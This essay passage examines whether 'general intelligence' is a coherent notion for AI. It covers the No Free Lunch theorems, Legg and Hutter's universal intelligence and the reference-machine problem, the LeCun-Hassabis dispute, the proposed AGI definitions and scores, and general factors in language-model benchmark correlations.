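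Language models have a similar bias towards simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas. For example, i × (i + 2) gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters also tended to produce repetitive strings such as 0, 1, 0, 1, so some of the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training text.

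This is good evidence that one learner can do better than chance in very different fields. It is weaker evidence that one learner can match specialised programs, because a network can beat chance at predicting airline delays and still lose to a program designed for tabular data. The sample also leaves out much of the world's noise, because researchers tend to publish data sets whose labels are predictable, but few people would want a program to predict noise.

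A low Kolmogorov complexity does not guarantee that anyone can learn the pattern, either. A short program can contain a modern cipher and its secret key, so the digits it produces by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have low complexity. Yet without the key, no known practical method can tell those digits from coin tosses.

The theorem also doesn't show that engineers must choose a special learner for each problem, though people use it to argue this. An engineer who looks at the data and picks a learner forms, together with the available learners, a single larger learner, and the theorem applies to that too. If it ruled out general learners, it would also rule out this arrangement. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could make the choice instead. If it picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's score on those examples would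 almost certainly be within a few percentage points of its true accuracy.

### A formula that favours simple worlds

If equal weights make learning impossible, the obvious alternative is to give simple problems more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

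Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a game of chess or a coin-guessing game, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

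Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter explain the chess computer Deep Blue's very low score in the same way. Chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue earns little in any other. They add that Garry Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

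However, the weights do not always favour breadth. An agent that mastered only the 3-bit environment would score 0.125 and beat the one that earned half the reward everywhere. The formula gives more weight to success in simpler environments, and an agent with broad abilities scores well because many environments are fairly simple.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. In practice, testers can only approximate K, as with Chollet's measure, and Legg and Veness (2011)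 acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test from the formula is not straightforward.

### The choice of language

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure every length on one reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They did not expect the choice of machine to matter much, because a program written for one machine can run on another with a translator added. The translator has the same length whatever the program, so switching machines raises complexity by at most that length.

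But even a fixed difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can distort the ranking. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum, or to "hell", where it is always zero. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. An agent that happens to choose heaven then scores above 0.999, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards, while a brilliant planner that happens to choose hell scores below 0.001.

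The result applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score when it uses the same machine as the test. If the two machines differ, AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent can. Any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score if the test uses a suitable machine.

A bad choice of machine does less harm to a program that only makes predictions, because the program makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before it learns from the data. An agent that acts may never see the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to hell. As long as the routine earns some reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never learns that the belief is false.

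These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find one by comparing the lengths of the translators between machines, but the averages he needed do not exist. Another proposal accepts only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard.

No weighting of tasks is therefore neutral. Weighting all possible tasks equally gives most of the weight to random ones, and weighting them by simplicity favours those that are simple to describe in the chosen language. A ranking that depends on the choice of weights can still be useful. Measures of inflation depend on which goods are counted, and statisticians learn a great deal from a basket that resembles what households buy. Anyone who ranks systems by generality has to name the range of tasks and defend the weights,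 and the best defence is usually that people have those tasks to do.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about much the same point in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

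Hassabis conceded, in line with the No Free Lunch theorem, that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution of tasks it is learning. But he argued that a system could be general in principle, and he based this argument on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A single Turing machine can run any program that any computer can. Hassabis argued that a general system's architecture could, in the same sense, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

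The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, and that his objection is to "the word general". He also interprets the No Free Lunch theorems there as meaning that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Wolpert's theorems do not quite show this, because they compare averages and do not count the tasks a learner can master. In a separate argument, LeCun does count those tasks.

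### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun had made the counting argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each is either active or inactive, and the brain has to decide whether the resulting pattern belongs to some category, such as "contains a face". Each way of sorting all possible patterns into yes and no is a different function. LeCun says a visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of these functions.

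In the interview he gives the number of functions as two to the power of one million, but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is far larger because each pattern can be labelled yes or no. With two fibres there are four patterns and 2^4 = 16 functions. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 functions, a number with 309 digits. With a million fibres there are about 10^301,030 patterns, and so about 2^(10^301,030) functions.

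Suppose a brain has a hundred trillion connections, each storing 32 bits. Those 3.2 × 10^15 bits can be set in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways, so the brain could embody at most that many functions, which is almost zero as a share of all the functions. LeCun's conclusion is correct, and his slip made it look weaker than it is.

The same calculation limits every other physical system too. A brain with that much storage could hold a complete table of answers for any function of 51 fibres, but not for every function of 52. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, the table would run out of room at 266 fibres. No physical object could compute more than a tiny fraction of the functions of a million fibres. The argument therefore cannot show that people are more specialised than some other possible system, or even distinguish a person's generality from a chess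 engine's.

Nearly all the functions in the count are also patternless. A typical one assigns yes or no to each pattern as if by tossing a coin, and its shortest description is about as long as the full table of 10^301,030 answers. Nobody could ask for such a function, because the request would be too long to finish. At eight bits a character, there are at most 2^8,000,000 different messages of a million characters. The imagined brain has far more states than that, so in principle it has room for a different response to every request of that length. It might still be unable to learn the right responses, but not for lack of storage.

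LeCun anticipates part of this objection. He says people think they are general because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp. His example is a gas. People can measure its temperature and pressure while ignoring the movements of individual molecules, which might contain strong patterns that human minds are not built to notice. This is a better argument than the count because it concerns real structure that people miss.

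LeCun also gives a more precise example, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the million fibres in a random but fixed order. He predicts that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart. Seeing through the scrambled nerve is still a task with a pattern. A list of every fibre's new position takes up about 2.3 megabytes, less than many photographs, and the rest of the task is ordinary vision. Nobody is going to do the experiment, but if LeCun is right, the human visual system is specialised for one arrangement of its inputs among many that are equally regular.

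The networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tables had the same kind of local connections, and they learned from data in which the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. But those tables were small compared with a million fibres, and LeCun claims only that the child would see less well. A programmer could also probably unscramble the signals by noting which fibres tend to be active together, since neighbouring points in a scene are usually alike, so the visual cortex may be specialised even if a person with a computer is not.

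### Running a program and finding it

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines sets a test that too many things pass, which is the opposite of the problem with LeCun's count. A new laptop with an empty disk can run any program that fits in its memory, so it approximates a Turing machine about as well as a brain does, but it has learned nothing. Learning means finding the right program from examples, which is much harder than running a program that someone supplies.

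One way to find a program that fits the data is to try every possible program, shortest first, until one does. If each program's running time is limited, this search will eventually find one that works within the limit, if one exists. But there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, programs of 300 bits, a length equal to fewer than 40 characters of text. Trying them all would take more trials than there are atoms in the observable universe, so assuming "enough time" assumes away most of the difficulty. LeCun makes a similar point about the General Problem Solver, whose makers did not foresee how often its search for a solution would be too large to finish.

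If Hassabis meant that one learning program could learn everything computable, his statement would be false even with unlimited time. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however many earlier digits it is given. Another predictor could learn that sequence easily, but it would fail in the same way on a sequence constructed from its own predictions. Hassabis spoke of what an architecture can learn, however, and he may have meant only that for every computable skill, the architecture could run some program that has it. This is true of laptops as well as of brains with enough pencils and paper.

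Current language models are not quite Turing machines even in that sense. Most are transformers, a type of network that does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Goldblum and colleagues note that this prevents transformers from carrying out many simple procedures. Writing out intermediate steps does not fully remove the limit, they add, because a model can refer back to only a limited amount of text. External memory would help with this.

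Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) by stressing that time and memory are finite. A learner with these limits has to work with the data it has, and how far it gets depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a doctor has the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about each patient and wants to predict whether a treatment will work. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers. If the outcome could depend on them in any way, the doctor would have to see a patient with every set, and results from a billion patients would not help predict the outcome for a new one. If the outcome depends on just one question, there are only 80 possible rules, because either answer to each question could predict success. Each patient whose answers are effectively random eliminates about half the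 wrong rules, so ten patients are usually enough to find the right one. A learner that assumes only one question matters will therefore succeed quickly on many simple problems, but it will fail whenever the outcome depends on two questions together.

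## Whether "general" only means "human"

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people learn using assumptions that evolution fitted to the tasks our ancestors had to do. In their view, people are specialists who cannot see what they lack, and "general intelligence" is a flattering name for human intelligence. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that Meta, then his employer, called its goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence" for this reason.

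### Good at what evolution required

The argument starts from natural selection. Our ancestors needed to walk, grasp things and make sense of what they saw, and those who did so badly left fewer descendants. Their survival didn't depend on skill at chess. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers find it harder to make machines do what people do without thinking, such as walking, than what people find difficult, such as playing chess. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that even a complicated task can feel easy because it was vital to survival.

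They then add LeCun's point that people overlook the tasks they cannot grasp. Bats, for example, find their way by echoes, and most people never notice that they lack this ability. So when people ask what an intelligent being can do "in general", they list the things people do and conclude that people are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues find this circular reasoning in two common claims. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as making complicated plans and reasoning about space. The other is that a person can specialise in anything, from plumbing to medicine. They are more sympathetic to the second claim because it concerns learning, but they think "anything" still means only the tasks that suit human learners.

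Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people but poor compared with the best programs, and they add that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun's version is "Chess. We suck." According to The Decoder, he explains that choosing a move means exploring a branching tree of possible replies, which people lack the speed and memory to do well.

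The example shows that people judge chess players by a human standard. It does not show that people are narrow, because it concerns how well they play, not the range of tasks they can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that this range is narrow by counting only the tasks that people can learn to a high level by a non-human standard. But any learner's range is narrow if the standard is high enough.

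The blind spots are a more serious worry, because nobody can list tasks that people haven't noticed. Still, people have noticed many things they can't do unaided, such as echolocation, and have built instruments that do some of them.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of AI's ultimate goal should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They call Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every environment it covers. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

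Goldfeder and colleagues reject most of the other definitions as inconsistent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that human cognition isn't general, so a system that matches it isn't either. They also reject Chollet's measure, partly because he wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction in terms.

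Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", twice in their table of verdicts. In one row they credit it to researchers at Google DeepMind and call it inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only part of all possible work. In the other they credit it to OpenAI and say nobody could assess it, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. The verdicts are compatible, since Goldfeder and colleagues note that a definition can fail in several ways.

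However, no definition of general ability can pass the tests for both feasibility and consistency if "general" has to mean "everything", because a definition that covers every task fails as infeasible and one that covers fewer fails as inconsistent. In ordinary English, "general" can mean something less. A general hospital treats most of the illnesses that people nearby are likely to have, and it is not inconsistent to call it general even though it doesn't treat animals.

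Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only a dispute about words. They reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general may try to imitate people and neglect useful tasks that no person can do. This is a sensible warning about which tasks to include, but it doesn't show that a goal covering a limited range of tasks is incoherent.

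### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". It would not need to have these skills at the start. They prefer to measure how quickly a system acquires skills rather than check off a fixed list of competencies.

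They use the word "utility" to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, but do not define it. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, leave the choice to others, and regard it as largely separate from their argument. Yet the choice determines which tasks outside the human domain count. Under either definition, that depends on human interests, because economic value depends on what people will pay for and societal agreement is agreement among people.

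The human standard therefore returns, but it now determines which tasks are worth doing and no longer limits them to tasks people can do. For example, a worn bearing in a wind turbine may give off sound too high for any person to hear, and the turbine's owner would gladly pay for a program that recognised it. SAI includes such a program, but a definition that covers only human abilities does not.

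SAI may also be harder to assess than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. "Any task humans can do" covers at least as many tasks as OpenAI's definition, which they fault for the length of its list. They could reply that testers need only time how fast a system learns a sample of new tasks, but OpenAI's definition could be tested on a sample too. Testers would also have to decide how much each task counts. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and Welsh in a year, and another takes a month for each, which one adapts faster depends on the weight given to each task.

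### Two assistants and no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this problem with weights into a separate argument, which would hold even if human abilities were much broader than Goldfeder and colleagues think. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. So they think "general" has a meaning and comes in degrees, but they deny that the degrees fall along a single line.

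To place systems on a single scale of intelligence, a tester would have to divide mental work into types of task, give each type a weight, test each system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine such a method giving a system an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be another method that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

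Suppose two AI assistants take the same test, which contains paperwork and advice on household repairs.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork tasks solved | 90% | 60% |
| Repair tasks solved | 20% | 60% |
| Average if paperwork counts for 80% | 76% | 60% |
| Average if paperwork counts for 30% | 41% | 60% |

A solicitor who gives paperwork a weight of 80 percent would rank A first, and a landlord who gives it 30 percent would rank B first. The two assistants tie at a weight of four sevenths, or about 57 percent. Nothing about the assistants makes the solicitor's weights more correct than the landlord's.

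But some comparisons have the same result under any weights. A third assistant that solved 95 percent of the paperwork and 65 percent of the repairs would beat both A and B for every customer, so the lack of a single scale doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel implicitly accept this when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

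Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses combine in patterns unfamiliar to us. They warn against taking one absurd error as proof that a system lacks general ability. An image program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which few people would do, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against taking a high IQ score as proof that a system has general ability. In people, IQ scores may go along with a wider set of abilities, but the same score need not mean the same thing in a machine.

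### An openly human yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately base their weighting of abilities on humans, because they consider people the only existing example of general intelligence. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percent of an "AGI score". A system that could do everything in the tests would score 100 percent and count as AGI.

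| Ability | An example of what it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Working out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
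| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a pictured maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly choosing the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
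| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores are out of date, since both models are much older than GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, made a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an article he wrote with Laura Hiscott. He gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. According to a later note on the article, newer models had made him more confident.

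Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because their parameters stayed fixed after training, so they could not keep learning from experience. A user could paste earlier conversations into a prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient workaround that fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja and Hiscott think long-term memory is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering will probably close the others.

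Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible choices. Because GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, no other set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's distance from AGI is much less certain, because it depends on how the scores are averaged. In a plain average, strength in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, gives zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines results from a range of averages that penalise low scores to different degrees, and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90 percent and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

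The standard covers only part of what people do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of sixteen, from which Hendrycks and colleagues removed six that are physical or sensory. They reasonably wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs, but a nurse or a carpenter might not recognise the result as the full range of human ability. The "well-educated adult" is also idealised. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score means mastering everything tested, not just having a university degree, so many graduates would fall short.

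Google DeepMind's graded scale instead compares AI with people skilled at the task, which Todd defends on the grounds that employers don't hire people at random. A system is graded "competent" if it matches the median skilled person and "expert" if it matches the 90th percentile. Compared with humans, then, the same program could draft contracts better than the average adult but worse than the average solicitor.

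A test written for people can also measure a different ability when a machine takes it. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists use to measure reasoning, the test-taker identifies the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did worse than most people when they received the puzzles as images. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The image version apparently measured how well these models perceived the shapes rather than how well they reasoned about them.

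A high score would not show that a system was general-purpose in the strict sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by picking the ones it is good at. But it adds that the definition measures coverage of these abilities and does not require a system to carry its skills over to new conditions. On-the-spot reasoning, worth a tenth of the total, does involve unfamiliar puzzles, but a company could prepare a multi-purpose system for most of the rest.

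### A few good ideas or many habits

People might still be a good model of generality if they handle new tasks in a way that machines do not. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that people do. They distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it cannot adapt them to a new kind of problem. Intelligent people do "more with less" because they can apply a few ideas to many problems. One such idea is the inverse square law, by which something becomes a quarter as strong when the distance doubles. It applies to gravity, electric forces and sound, so a student who understands it in one case can use it in another with little change.

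Krakauer and colleagues also describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols, each for a different context. Both species could learn by trial and error to infer which context they were in, and the activity of neurons in the hippocampus came to reflect this. A short verbal explanation produced the same pattern of activity in people within minutes, but monkeys could not learn this way. Krakauer and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated anything similar in a language model.

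The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks this picture gives people too much credit. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he argues that most human skill consists of a very large stock of learned patterns, each useful in a small area. He begins with experiments that the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

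The participants had already read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines under the roads would explode if a large force crossed them, so the general sent small groups along several roads at once. In one experiment, which presented the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution to the tumour problem unprompted. In another, between 35 and 43 percent did. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 percent gave a complete or partial solution in another.

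Fifteen people are too few for a reliable estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from about 4 to 48 percent. But the effect of the hint is large, which suggests that the difficulty lies in noticing that the general's idea applies. Most people could use the idea once somebody pointed it out. That fits Krakauer and colleagues' point about instruction, though it counts against their picture of people who spot such connections for themselves.

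Kilov also cites evidence about experts. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, but earlier practice on the simulator did. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists, whose job involves searching images, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adjusting than weaker ones, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices with a tax law that replaced an old one.

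Kilov concludes from this that general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", a collection of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no ideas in common. One module might diagnose eye diseases and another read legal documents. He argues that if people count as intelligent despite having narrow and brittle skills, it would be inconsistent to deny that such a machine is intelligent.

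His evidence does undermine the idea that experts mostly work from a few deep principles, but it is weaker support for the archipelago. The radiologists' training did not help them find Waldo, but they could still look for him about as well as anyone else, without any preparation. The bridge players could still play under the new rules, only less well. In each case the expert skill did not transfer, and some slower, more ordinary ability took over. An archipelago with no module for picture puzzles would have no such ability to fall back on.

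Kilov accepts that people can learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields, and says they usually do so by learning more about each field. People can therefore add to their own specialised abilities. A collection of modules that could do the same would have a good claim to be general, whereas one that couldn't would be multi-purpose.

### Other animals

If general ability also appeared in other species, it would be harder to dismiss as a human conceit. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that animals fit such a pattern. They say, without giving figures, that many species are very good at a few tasks that matter for their survival and poor at many others, and that different skills correlate poorly between species and, to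 some extent, within them.

Comparing species doesn't show whether abilities go together within a species. A bat is better than a dog at using echoes and worse at following a scent, so no single ranking of the two species predicts both skills. But the dogs that learn one task fastest could still tend to learn other tasks fastest. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same dogs several unrelated tasks and compare their scores.

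Even a clear general factor in dogs would not show that dogs have a wide range of abilities. It would describe how individual dogs differ on the tasks in the test, and all of them might be unable to learn anything else. The same is true of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more simply that apes presumably have some general intelligence although they can't spell, and that it is hard to say why the standard should be a human rather than an ape.

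### Word processors, chess and physics

One answer is that people set the standard because the machines are for people. The height of a kitchen worktop depends on human bodies but is still definite. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* makes this argument in reply to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Vallor means that the concept refers to nothing real and that scientists can explain more by studying particular capabilities.

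The blog largely accepts this about science but not about products. "Word processing" is not a natural kind either. It covers a bundle of jobs that large numbers of typists and secretaries used to do, but everyone knows what a word processor is. AGI could likewise be a machine that does enough intellectual work, well enough, for people to use it instead of hiring someone. That goal is coherent as long as somebody specifies which work is included.

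Defenders of a human standard for general intelligence have to apply it consistently. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that general intelligence has no exact threshold but does have clear cases, since people have it and pocket calculators don't. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case that current AI has it too. According to UC San Diego's Erika Johnson, they describe levels of evidence that rise from ordinary conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discoveries, and hold that the best language models had reached the first two.

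Daniel Story, one of the blog's readers, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then call it anthropocentric to object that such systems have no bodies. If human tasks set the standard, a critic may fairly ask about those that involve movement. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by stating at the outset that they exclude physical skills.

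Hassabis answered LeCun's remark about chess by saying it is amazing that people invented the game at all. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people naturally invent games that suit them, which is probably true of chess. That reply is much less convincing for physics. Nobody designed the behaviour of electrons to suit human minds, and understanding it gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage, yet people worked out equations that predict it very accurately. Evolution produced learners whose range extends well beyond the tasks they were selected for. That range still has limits, and in physics people have relied heavily on writing and instruments to extend it.

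Kilov attributes more of scientific success to luck. He cites evidence that scientists cannot reliably tell which of their ideas will succeed, and that more productive scientists have more successes mainly because they make more attempts. He compares great scientists to the winners of a coin-tossing contest, and says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct figure is about 207, which if anything helps his case, since it means chance produces more apparent prodigies. But luck can only help someone who is able to have an idea and check it, and a monkey cannot do either with a theory of electrons.

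Physics is also the work of many thousands of people over several centuries, and none of them could have produced it alone. Comparing AI with "humans" can therefore mean comparing it with one person or with everyone who has ever written anything down. Hendrycks and colleagues chose one well-educated adult and explicitly excluded the combined knowledge of all such adults, so their AGI is a much more modest goal than a machine that could have discovered physics by itself.

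## What correlated benchmark scores show

Psychologists usually infer general ability from correlations between people's scores on different tests, and researchers have recently applied their methods to language models. In nearly every collection of scores, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. One possible explanation is that a single general ability lies behind all the scores.

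### How to calculate a general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in Classics tended to do well in French (a correlation of 0.83) and at telling musical notes apart (0.66). A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise perfectly together, and a correlation of 0 means that they show no such tendency. Spearman proposed that every test draws on a single general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that test. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations could arise without g. He argued that if the mind contains many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a large sample of them, two tests will correlate because their samples overlap.

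Suppose four AI systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Chess | Translation | Chest scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| System B | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| System C | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| System D | 80 | 75 | 85 |

A researcher first puts the tests on a common scale, by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The average chess score is 50, so A's score of 20 becomes −1.21. The correlations between the tests are 0.94 for chess and translation, 0.96 for chess and scans, and 0.98 for translation and scans. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from system to system:

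G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are a system's rescaled scores, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights whose squares add up to 1. The weighted sum with the largest variance is called the first principal component. In this example the three weights are almost equal, so G ranks the systems much as a plain average would. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. G has a variance of 2.92, which is 97 percent of the total.

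That percentage mostly reflects the average correlation between tests. If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/K of the variance. With 12 tests, that is 8 percent when r is 0, 54 percent when r is 0.5 and 75 percent when r is 0.73. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation unique to each test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those for principal components.

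As with dogs, a general factor in AI systems would describe how the systems differ from one another, not how broad their abilities are. It also would not supply the single scale of intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject, because the weight it gives each test depends on which tests and test-takers the researcher includes.

### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. The average in people is about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent usually found in people. They also cite studies that found general factors in dogs, orangutans and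 deer.

The difference between models and people may be partly due to the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so luck has little effect on its score. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good set of tests for people. None involved spatial reasoning, and nine of the twelve were parts of one large multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. The three tests of specialised knowledge were nearly equivalent, with correlations of 0.98 or more.

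A single factor did not describe these scores well either. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a model with a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only accumulated expertise.

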